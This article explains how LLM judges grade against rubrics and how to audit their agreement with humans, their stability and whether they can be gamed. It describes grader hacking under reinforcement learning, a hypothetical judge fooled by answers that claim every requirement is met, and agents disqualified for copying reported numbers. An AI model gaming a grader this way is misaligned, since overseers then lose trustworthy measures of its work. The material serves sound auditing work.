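# LLM judges that grade against a rubric, and how to audit whether they can be gamed

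## How an LLM judge grades work against a rubric

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies to prompts. An LLM judge is an LLM used as a grader. It receives a task, an answer to the task and a list of criteria, called the rubric, and writes verdicts that software converts into a score. Each criterion usually has a weight, so a medical answer can lose more points for omitting a dangerous drug interaction than for a clumsy sentence. The candidate is the person or AI system that wrote the answer, such as a student or a new version of a company's chatbot.

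Developers turned to LLM judges because many tasks have no single right answer for a program to match. Older automatic metrics counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, and they tracked human preferences poorly, as Wolfe recounts in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. After GPT-4 appeared, researchers began asking a strong model for a grade, and their prompts gradually changed from general requests to itemised rubrics. Rubric judges now score benchmarks and supply rewards in training, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

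### One grading call, from template to score

A grading call starts from a template. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a grading service the company has offered developers, describes a template with slots for the test item (the question, perhaps with a reference answer) and the candidate's output. The software fills both slots, then sends the text to the judge as an ordinary prompt. The developer also chooses the judge model, the range of allowed scores and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

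A rubric prompt also needs rules for interpreting the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, prints its judge prompt in full. The judge must return an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion. If a criterion has several parts, all of them must hold, but the answer need not contain every example introduced with "such as" or "including". An answer about saving electricity that mentions only LED bulbs can therefore still pass. Some criteria describe faults, such as "is overly verbose", and have negative weights. The judge reports only whether the description fits, and the weight determines whether a "true" verdict raises or lowers the score. The correct verdict for a concise answer is therefore "false", and a judge that writes "true" because the answer is good penalizes it by mistake.

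This prompt and the one in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) both put the explanation before the verdict. According to Wolfe, a judge scores more accurately when it explains first.

The last step is the parser, the code that extracts the verdicts from the judge's reply, and it can change the grade. OpenAI's parser records 0 for any reply that is not a number, so a garbled reply and a worthless answer get the same score. The technical reference for the same service, also titled *Graders*, lists separate flags for parsing errors and refusals, which help developers who check them. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, instead gives the judge a fixed response format and retries each call up to three times. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* is a tutorial on the reward component of OpenEnv, a framework for building environments in which AI models learn from rewards. Its sample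 prompt has the judge rate clarity from 0 to 10, but according to a comment beside the code, one setting clamps the extracted score to the range from 0 to 1. If the comment is accurate, ratings of 1 and 10 both become 1 under that setting.

An audit should test the whole judge configuration (model version, prompt, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving system), because changing any part makes a new judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays in Portuguese and English and compared five pairs of older and newer models under the same rubric prompt. All five changes shifted the general level of the marks, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. He could not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new serving software, which is a reason to count both as part of the judge. One of his judges also became unavailable mid-study,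 when its provider restricted access to it as a legacy model. The sample code in OpenAI's guide has the same problem, since it uses a version of the model o4-mini that OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

### One answer or two, one call or many

The call described above grades one answer by itself. A judge can also compare two answers to the same task and pick the better one, and there is evidence that this works better for ranking. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model answer 30 legal tasks, each at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then graded the answers both ways. Comparisons recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 would be perfect), against 0.150 for rubric scores, and took less than half the time. LLM graders showed the same pattern. This does not show that rubrics fail in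 general, because the "right" order is only the one the prompts aimed to produce, and the result may depend on the particular rubrics used.

Rubrics still have two advantages over preferences between pairs of answers. A candidate can dispute a rubric grade criterion by criterion, whereas a large set of preferences is hard to break down afterwards. A rubric can also show whether an answer is good enough, which a school or a release team usually needs to know and a preference between two answers doesn't show.

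The designer must also decide whether to send the judge all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. The argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a general impression of the work influences each mark. Psychologists described this effect in human raters a century ago. Sunkavalli found that scoring each dimension of an essay in a separate call halved it. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses a single call for rubrics of 16 to 77 criteria. The stated reason is that the judge then sees the complete answer for each verdict, but this is a weak reason because a separate call can include the complete answer too. A better reason is that a single call costs less, although Rao and Callison-Burch report that cost rises far less than the number of requests.

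Whether a judge grades criteria one at a time or all together seems to matter little for accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues regraded medical answers one criterion at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions with both methods.

Both modes produce one verdict per criterion. A designer can instead give the judge the criteria with their weights and ask for a single overall score, which Wolfe calls implicit aggregation. The designer then doesn't have to choose a formula, but nobody can check how the judge added up the score.

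### Adding up the verdicts

Suppose a rubric has three merits, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and one fault worth −4, such as a fabricated citation. Designers commonly use one of two formulas to calculate the score.

The points-earned score adds the weights of all criteria that hold, including the negative weights of faults, and divides by the sum of the positive weights, here 10. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional questions in law and finance, uses this score for its main results. The avoidance-credit score also gives points for every fault the answer avoids, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights, here 14. Mahmoud and colleagues use this score as a training reward.

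| Answer | Points-earned score | Avoidance-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the 5 and the 2, avoids the fault | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| Meets the 5 and the 2, commits the fault | 3/10 = 0.30 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Meets only the 2, commits the fault | −2/10 = −0.20 | 2/14 = 0.14 |
| Empty | 0/10 = 0 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

An empty answer fabricates nothing, so it gets 0.29 under the avoidance-credit score even though the judge has made no mistake. The exact score depends on the rubric. If the merits add up to 3 points and the faults to 7, an empty answer gets 0.70, which would clear a pass mark of 0.5.

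Within a single rubric, both formulas rank all answers in the same order. If P is the sum of the positive weights, N is the total size of the negative ones and s is the points-earned score, then the avoidance-credit score is (P·s + N)/(P + N), which rises in a straight line with s. Under both formulas, the empty answer beats the poor attempt in the third row. The choice of formula matters when someone compares scores with a fixed pass mark or averages them over rubrics with different shares of faults. It matters less in training methods that only compare several answers to the same prompt.

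Avoidance credit is also useful for comparing models within categories such as legal accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent formula for this because, for some questions, a category contains only faults and there are no positive weights to divide by. Avoidance credit also gives the same score whether the rubric lists "contains a fabricated citation" at −4 or "contains no fabricated citation" at +4, which express the same rule. The points-earned score depends on the wording, and with the positive version it gives the empty answer 4/14, as avoidance credit does. A designer who picks the points-earned formula to avoid rewarding empty answers therefore also needs to check how the rubric phrases its faults.

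*MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, removes the free credit under either wording. It gives each criterion a reference value, the score it would get if the condition the judge looks for were absent, and subtracts that value from the criterion's score before summing. Avoiding a fabricated citation then earns nothing, and including one loses 4 points. In the example, this restores the scores of 0.70 and 0.

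Smaller scoring conventions can change a score just as much. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately allows negative scores because a wrong answer with fabrications misleads the reader, which is worse than being unhelpful. PRBench applies a floor of zero to a model's average score, but not to its scores on individual answers. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, by default drops any criterion the judge cannot assess and removes its points from the denominator. If the judge abstained on the 3-point criterion, the first row's answer would rise from 0.70 to a perfect 7/7.

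### Where the grades go

The most familiar use of LLM judges with rubrics is in benchmarks. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions with 19,356 criteria. An LLM judge applied each criterion separately to the answers of 20 models. In November 2025, the best scores on the hardest questions were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. Akyürek and colleagues published the questions and rubrics but kept another set private to detect whether later models had learned from the public set.

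The second use is marking student work. Teachers already use AI to help grade classroom assessments (Peetz Stephens, *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, 2026). The better-documented case of large-scale marking uses a different technology, an automated engine that Texas introduced in December 2023 to score written answers on its state tests. People review a quarter of its scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Officials stress that the engine is not generative AI, so it is not an LLM judge, but it too learned from human-scored answers to give the marks a person would. Schools can request a rescore by a human. For the reading tests, they made 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 the next year and 64,489 in spring 2026.

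A release gate is a rule that passes or blocks a new version of a system according to its grades. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who adapt a model to their own task, describes a workflow that could include one. In its example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's data security. Half of the grade comes from an exact match on "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half from an LLM judge that rates the explanation between 0 and 1. The developer evaluates saved versions of the model, revises the data or the grader if necessary, and then deploys the result. In the guide, the developer uses judgement to decide when to deploy, but setting a minimum grade for deployment would make this a release gate.

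The same workflow has a fourth use for the grader, which is to train the model it assesses. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's guide states that this training uses the same set of graders as its evaluations, and the OpenAI reference calls the field that holds a grader's result "reward". Hugging Face's tutorial recommends using one grader for both purposes because it is convenient to have a single object define a good response. OpenAI is now withdrawing its version. Its evaluation platform is scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Other systems can still use one grader for both purposes, since any function that turns an answer into a number can serve as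 a test or as a reward.

### Selection without training

OpenAI's guide warns that training a model against a judge can lead to "grader hacking", in which the model scores highly with the judge but poorly with human experts. Training is only one form of selection pressure, which is any process that keeps what scores well. Other forms include picking the best of many answers, editing a prompt until the grade improves, and resubmitting after a failure. The table compares these three with reinforcement learning.

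| Use | Who or what is selected | By what | Over how many tries | What they can see of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model's behaviour | Updates that favour high-scoring answers | Up to about a million graded answers in one run | Nothing but the effect of the reward |
| Benchmark | Models, and the versions of them that developers publish | Rankings, and developers' own choice of version | One published score, any number of private runs | Often the questions, the rubric and the judge's prompt |
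| Student work | Students, and ways of writing and teaching | Marks | One exam, sometimes a rescore, many cohorts | Past marks and any published scoring guide |
| Release gate | Versions of a system | A pass mark | One per version, until a version passes | Often everything, including the judge's explanations |

The figure for reinforcement learning comes from the medical experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues, which used 12,519 prompts, 16 answers to each, and five passes through the set. No gate receives that many submissions. But an engineer can often learn more from each one, as the last column shows. The model had no access to the rubric during training and could improve only by trial and error, while an engineer whose new version fails a gate can often read which criterion it failed and why.

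When candidates are selected by a judge's grades, the outcome depends on the judge's stability and gameability. A judge is stable if its grade stays the same when nothing relevant to quality has changed, for example when it grades the same answer again. Gameability is how far a candidate can raise its grade without improving its work. A judge may agree well with human graders on ordinary answers and still be unstable or easy to game.

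An unstable judge can be gamed just by resubmitting the same work. If work that should fail has a one in ten chance of passing, and the judge grades each submission independently, then ten submissions give it a 65% chance of passing at least once. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as people resubmit after a failure and stop after a pass.

A perfectly stable judge can also be gamed if it consistently rewards something other than quality. In a trial led from Cambridge, three AI models marked 761 psychology essays from British universities. They gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*. A student who noticed this could gain marks by padding essays, and the habit would spread through a year group without anyone training a model to exploit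 the judge.

A legitimate tactic spread in a similar way in Texas, where school districts applied to have tests rescored. A school-accountability expert told KSAT that superintendents had learned of the procedure from one another and from the media. Nearly 90% of the districts and charter networks that applied had at least one reading score raised. Many of those corrections were presumably deserved, and human graders had given 42% of the scores that the state raised. Yet only pupils whose districts applied had a second chance at a higher mark.

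## Checking the judge against human graders

Developers usually test a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. The result is an agreement figure, such as 95% or 0.83, and many papers offer little else as evidence that their judge works. The significance of this figure depends on the formula used and on how well the human graders agreed with one another.

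### Agreement on verdicts

When the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which the judge and the human grader give the same verdict. It can be badly misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose human graders mark 900 of 1,000 criteria as met. A judge that writes "met" every time, without reading the answers, agrees with them on 90% of the criteria.

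Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let pₒ be the observed agreement, and let pₑ be the agreement that would arise by chance if the judge and the human kept their overall rates of "met" and "not met" but gave their verdicts independently. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals pₒ, so kappa is 0.

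F1 measures how well the judge matches the human on one verdict, such as "not met". Precision is the share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's "not met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The judge that always writes "met" has an F1 of 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met". Macro F1 is the average of these two scores, here 0.47. It gives both verdicts equal weight even when one is rare, which is why *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses it.

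| Judge | Share of criteria that humans mark as met | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "met" | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Matches humans on 90% of met and 90% of unmet criteria | 90% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| The same judge on a harder test | 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

As the last two rows show, kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts, so kappas from different benchmarks are hard to compare. If almost every criterion has the same verdict, kappa can be near zero while raw agreement is near 100%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa and reports measures that are less sensitive to skewed labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures. This seems better, because a low kappa can also reflect a real problem with the judge.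 For example, if the judge and the human each mark 970 of 1,000 criteria as met and agree on 950, kappa is only 0.14 because the judge found just 5 of the 30 failures the human found. Those 30 verdicts matter most in a release gate. A developer who publishes the four underlying counts (both "met", both "not met", and the two kinds of disagreement) lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

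Raw agreement is often much higher than kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median raw agreement of 0.83 between judges and experts across 13 studies, but one study with a raw agreement of 0.80 had a kappa of 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that choose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap is probably because their raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was about 10 percentage points.

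### How three rubric benchmarks checked their judges

HealthBench is an OpenAI medical benchmark in which a judge uses rubrics to grade a model's answers to health questions. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. The judge agreed with physicians as often as two physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time, so its score is not weak by human standards.

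*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 requirements for 20 papers, and grading by hand took experts tens of hours per paper. To check the judge, the researchers graded replication attempts for five papers themselves and used their grades as the correct answers. As the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing, at about $66 per attempt. A larger model, o1, scored 0.84 and cost $830 per attempt. The researchers' grades cover many requirements but only five papers, so it is hard to know how well the judge would do on other papers.

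In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 papers. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scores an attempt from 0 to 10 by tracing each reported number to the run that produced it, and a score of 8 or more counts as "reproduced". Three human graders scored all 396 attempts that started, one grader per attempt, without seeing the judge's scores. Against the human grades, the judge's F1 for "reproduced" was 0.82.

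Salunkhe and colleagues set this figure beside PaperBench's 0.83, but PaperBench's judge decides on small requirements. RECLAIM's F1 measures agreement on which whole attempts pass, and passes are fairly rare. The judge passed 73 attempts. If the human graders also passed 73, an F1 of 0.82 means that both passed about 60 of the same attempts and that the judge passed about 13 that the humans failed. Raw agreement would be 93%, but a judge that failed every attempt would reach 82%.

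An overall agreement figure can also hide a criterion that the judge applies badly. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas against a human consensus were between 0.56 and 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge with good overall agreement could still be unreliable on an important criterion, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Developers should therefore report agreement for each criterion, or at least for each one that can decide the outcome.

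### Agreement on scores

Many judges give marks on a scale, and for these researchers often report a correlation. If x is the human's score for an answer, y is the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human's is 1 whenever they rise together in a straight line, even if the judge scores every essay 200 points lower. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the two scores, would be 200 in that case. Dividing it by the length of the scale gives a normalised error that can be compared across tests with different scales. Quadratic-weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

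*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of building a judge by their normalised error. The judges graded work that experts had already scored: school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, written answers about biology techniques, and AI agents' attempts to order DNA from a supplier. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, did best overall. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, its error was 0.134 on the essays, 0.098 on the harmful requests, 0.120 on the biology answers and 0.038 on the DNA orders. This was an improvement of 9 percentage points on the DNA orders and 25 on the harmful requests over weaker baseline judges using the same kind of prompt. Grading each rubric item in a separate call brought no consistent gain, although it seemed to help smaller models with the biology answers.

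Automatic prompt optimisation often made the judges worse. On the DNA orders, it left four different models with the same error, 0.188, which suggests that they were giving every attempt the same score. If so, a judge can be off by less than a fifth of the scale on average without assessing the work. Like raw agreement, mean absolute error can therefore make an uninformative judge look accurate, so a developer should compare a judge's error with that of a constant grade.

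Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-experts, in which three administrative assistants graded essays and three research assistants graded biology answers. The judge's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, where the difference could easily be chance. The judge cost less than a thousandth as much. This is some evidence for replacing untrained graders with a judge, but not for replacing experts, whose scores served as the reference.

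### Twelve essay graders

Neither correlation nor mean absolute error shows whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient. Sunkavalli focused on this question in his study of 12 essay-grading judges. He pre-registered the study, fixing his hypotheses and analyses before collecting data so that he could not pick the most striking analysis afterwards. The judges scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English school essays, each three times.

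On the Brazilian essays, all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. That is a gap of 219 points out of 1,000 between two judges with correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. ENEM markers score five competencies in steps of 40 points, so the gap is more than a full step on every competency. Researchers who study exams use the term "severity" for a grader's tendency to score high or low. Trained people also differ in severity, but much less than the judges did. The two human raters of each English essay set differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

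A designer can correct for a judge's severity with anchor essays, which both people and the judge have marked. The average difference between their marks is the amount to add to the judge's scores. Sunkavalli measured the remaining error as root-mean-square error, which resembles mean absolute error but gives large misses more weight. On essays outside the anchor set, the judges' average error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well as their level brought it to 154, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. So 30 to 100 anchors remove most of the error that calibration can remove, but that is a modest part of the total. The rest is disagreement about particular essays, which no general adjustment can correct.

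With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed under the harshest of the cheaper judges. Calibration with 100 anchors cut these wrongful failures to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted. He devised these calibration tests after the registration, so they are exploratory.

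A constant correction can also be wrong for part of the score range. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. A third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Severity also changes with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared three leading models with physicians on several kinds of medical case. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three models on one set of diagnostic cases, but on another its scores were 15 points below the physicians'. Anchors from one exam therefore may not work for the next.

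One or two calls per essay already gave reproducible scores. Averaging more calls, a common remedy for unreliable grades, would only have estimated the same biased score more precisely. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's marks differed more from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's did.

The judges' sub-scores also showed the halo effect when one call covered all five competencies. In the pre-registered comparison, the effect seemed stronger than in trained people, but those people had marked different essays under a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same traits on the same essays as two human raters, no judge showed more halo than the more affected rater. He treats it as an open question whether judges show more halo than people, but the case for scoring each competency in a separate call does not depend on the answer.

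The upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 caused the largest version shift, lowering scores by 133 points. If a school had made this upgrade between two year groups, the second would have appeared to write much worse even if both wrote equally well. Agreement statistics also changed in four of the five version changes, although Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would not affect them. But anchor essays also show the direction and size of a shift, which agreement statistics don't. Rescoring 20 anchor essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

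He also tested whether correcting for severity changed which judge agreed best with people, and found no change larger than chance could produce. Severity matters most when the score itself has consequences, as with a pass mark, and less when the scores are only used for ranking.

The study's Brazilian marks came from online correction platforms that do not document their graders, so it is uncertain how far the judges' scores were from the human standard. This uncertainty does not affect the 219-point gap between judges. The judges also had to reply with only a score, and might have done better if they had been allowed to explain their reasoning first.

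### When the human graders disagree

In 22.5% of HealthBench cases, physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Only some of this disagreement is error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a grader reads the instructions. Two careful people may differ over whether a remark is "demeaning" because the word can be read in more than one way.

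In the simpler case, where every criterion has a right verdict, physicians' mistakes limit how often an accurate judge can agree with them. Suppose each physician finds the right verdict 85% of the time, and physicians and judges make their mistakes independently. Two physicians then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of verdicts, close to the top of HealthBench's range. A judge that agrees with a physician 74.5% of the time is as accurate as a physician. A perfect judge would agree with a physician 85% of the time, so a developer who required 95% agreement would reject even a perfect judge.

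Inferring accuracy from agreement assumes that graders make mistakes independently, which they may not. If physicians and the judge both favour long, confident answers, they will agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Matching the human level of agreement therefore shows that the judge could replace one of the human graders on similar answers, but not that either of them is right.

It also requires a good estimate of the human level. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the human graders' mean of 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Many studies have too few shared cases for this test. *DischargeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, had only 20 shared cases for its ratings of conversation quality. The 95% interval for the correlation between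 physicians ran from −0.09 to 0.49, so the physicians may have agreed no better than chance. RECLAIM has only one human grader per attempt, so it has no figure for agreement between humans.

More graders per answer would help, but the number needed depends on what the study is measuring. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which found that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item, whereas three to five is usual. If the aim is only to compare a system with the majority verdict, the same budget is better spent on more items with a few raters each, although that verdict doesn't distinguish a 3–2 split from a unanimous vote.

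Disagreement between human graders also helps identify vague criteria. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests whether models ask scientists the right clarifying questions. Its judges agreed least with human graders on the measures where the graders disagreed most with each other, and the researchers kept those measures as secondary diagnostics. In such cases, rewriting the criterion may help more than replacing the judge.

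### Ordinary answers and gamed ones

Even excellent agreement between a judge and human graders applies only to the kind of answers in the sample. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found that its judge matched trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, and the paper warns that the result may not carry over to other models' answers. Answers that a candidate has shaped to score well with the judge differ even more from the sample.

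Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer that opens by claiming to have checked every requirement, and that one ordinary answer in 1,000 opens this way. A validation set of 1,000 answers would contain about one example, so the flaw would lower agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points. Once training or an engineer's repeated edits select for this opening, every answer may use it, and the judge will then be wrong about every answer that doesn't deserve full marks. The agreement study would have been accurate for the answers it covered but would not have predicted this failure.

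RECLAIM's sample included some dishonest work, since the judge disqualified 53 attempts for serious violations such as copying a number from the paper. But each agent tried each paper only once and had no chance to learn what this judge would miss.

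## Testing whether the grades are stable

A developer can test a judge's stability without any human grades. The developer first has the judge grade the same answers several times to see how much the grades vary when nothing has changed. The developer then alters the answers, the rubric or the judge's instructions in ways that should have a predictable effect on the grades. After checking that each alteration makes the intended change, the developer has the judge grade again and compares the results with the variation among the original grades.

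An invariant probe is an alteration that should leave the grade as it was, such as a change of layout. A directional probe should move the grade in a known direction, as deleting a required fact should lower it. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, present a tool that runs the whole procedure. A language model suggests which probes suit the test, and the developer can edit the list. The tool's catalogue has 16 invariant probes and 7 directional ones, including these:

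| What the probe changes | The grade should stay the same | The grade should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | Reword them | – |
| Rubric | Reorder or reword the criteria | – |
| Task | Reword it, or add irrelevant background | Add a requirement that the answer does not meet |
| Answer | Change its format or tone | Remove required content, or insert a factual error |
| Pair of answers | Swap their order | – |

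### The baseline flip rate

The baseline flip rate is how often a judge changes its grade when its input stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, calculates it as the share of pairs of runs on the same item that disagree, whereas Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge passes an answer in seven of ten runs, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so the flip rate is 47% by Ayyagari's formula and 30% by Yagubyan's.

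Ayyagari tested four judges on Google's cloud platform with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, settings that many developers expect to make grades reproducible. Each judge compared ten models' answers with a reference model's, and repeated every comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9%. It gave the same verdict all ten times in seven out of eight comparisons. In the rest, which were probably close calls, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

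Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar flip rate, 5.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts. Some of this difference may be due to caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. Ayyagari did not disable caching, which would make a judge look steadier than it is. Developers who measure a baseline should turn caching off where they can.

Yagubyan found more instability by choosing pairs of answers close in quality. Over 50 runs at the default temperature, the verdicts of two older OpenAI models differed from each model's own majority verdict 13.3% and 13.9% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the models were more consistent but still changed some verdicts. The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which may have caused some of the changes.

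The number of repeats needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Ayyagari recommends at least five, which is enough to estimate a judge's average flip rate over hundreds of answers but too few to estimate it well for any single answer. Even if all five runs agree, the 95% interval for the chance of a different verdict extends from 0 to about 45%. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

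Flips matter much less for averages than for single grades, such as a student's grade on one essay. If a judge switches between "win" and "loss" at a rate f, independently for each of n comparisons, the win rates from two runs will typically differ by about √(f/n). With a flip rate of 5% and 500 comparisons, that is one percentage point. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same five models at the top in all ten runs.

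### Why identical calls give different grades

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word, removes some of the variation. Grades can still vary because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model computes an enormous number of sums, and the order of the additions can change with the number of customers' requests that the provider's servers process together in a batch. The same request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

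Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the problem to these batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding alone does not cause it, because the hardware can give exactly the same result each time it processes the same batch. The differences are tiny, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they change the model's choice only when two options are almost equally probable. But if a choice changes early in a judge's explanation, the rest of the explanation may change too and lead to a different verdict.

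Some newer models also give the same answer different scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each scored 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at a temperature of zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically identical scores each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

Scale AI reports much larger movements from its evaluation of a chatbot for students, in which judges checked whether the chatbot stayed on topic, resisted manipulation and avoided giving away answers. Results on the same test moved by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The company often makes changes it expects to improve a system by about 5%, and it could not detect improvements that small against so much noise.

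Scale AI attributes the movement partly to batches and partly to mixture of experts, a design in which a model sends each piece of text to a few of its specialised parts. The choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. These mechanisms could explain many separate flips, but by the formula above, independent flips should largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of answers. Unless the test set was small, a 10% movement suggests that something affected many answers at once. Scale AI also mentions that providers keep modifying their models. This seems a better explanation for changes this large, given how far version upgrades shifted essay marks in Sunkavalli's study.

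Developers who run a model on their own hardware can remove the effect of batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, that does this. The judge would then have a baseline flip rate of zero, and nobody could gain a pass by resubmitting identical work. But there would still be close calls, and a candidate who resubmitted with an added space or a changed word might still get a different verdict.

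### Why a test needs directional probes

A judge can be perfectly stable and still give worthless grades. One that gives every answer 7 out of 10 has a baseline flip rate of zero and passes every invariant probe. Only directional probes expose it, because it also gives 7 to an answer with the key fact removed.

A judge in Hassell and colleagues' results partly fits this description. They tested three models on three datasets. In MT-Bench, the judge scores conversations from 1 to 10. In Search Arena, it picks the better of two answers to a question that requires a web search, and in GSM8K it decides whether the solution to a school maths problem is correct. Two different models wrote the probes, and the ranges below cover both.

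| Dataset | Judge | Accuracy | Flips on repeats | Flips on harmless edits | Degraded answers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
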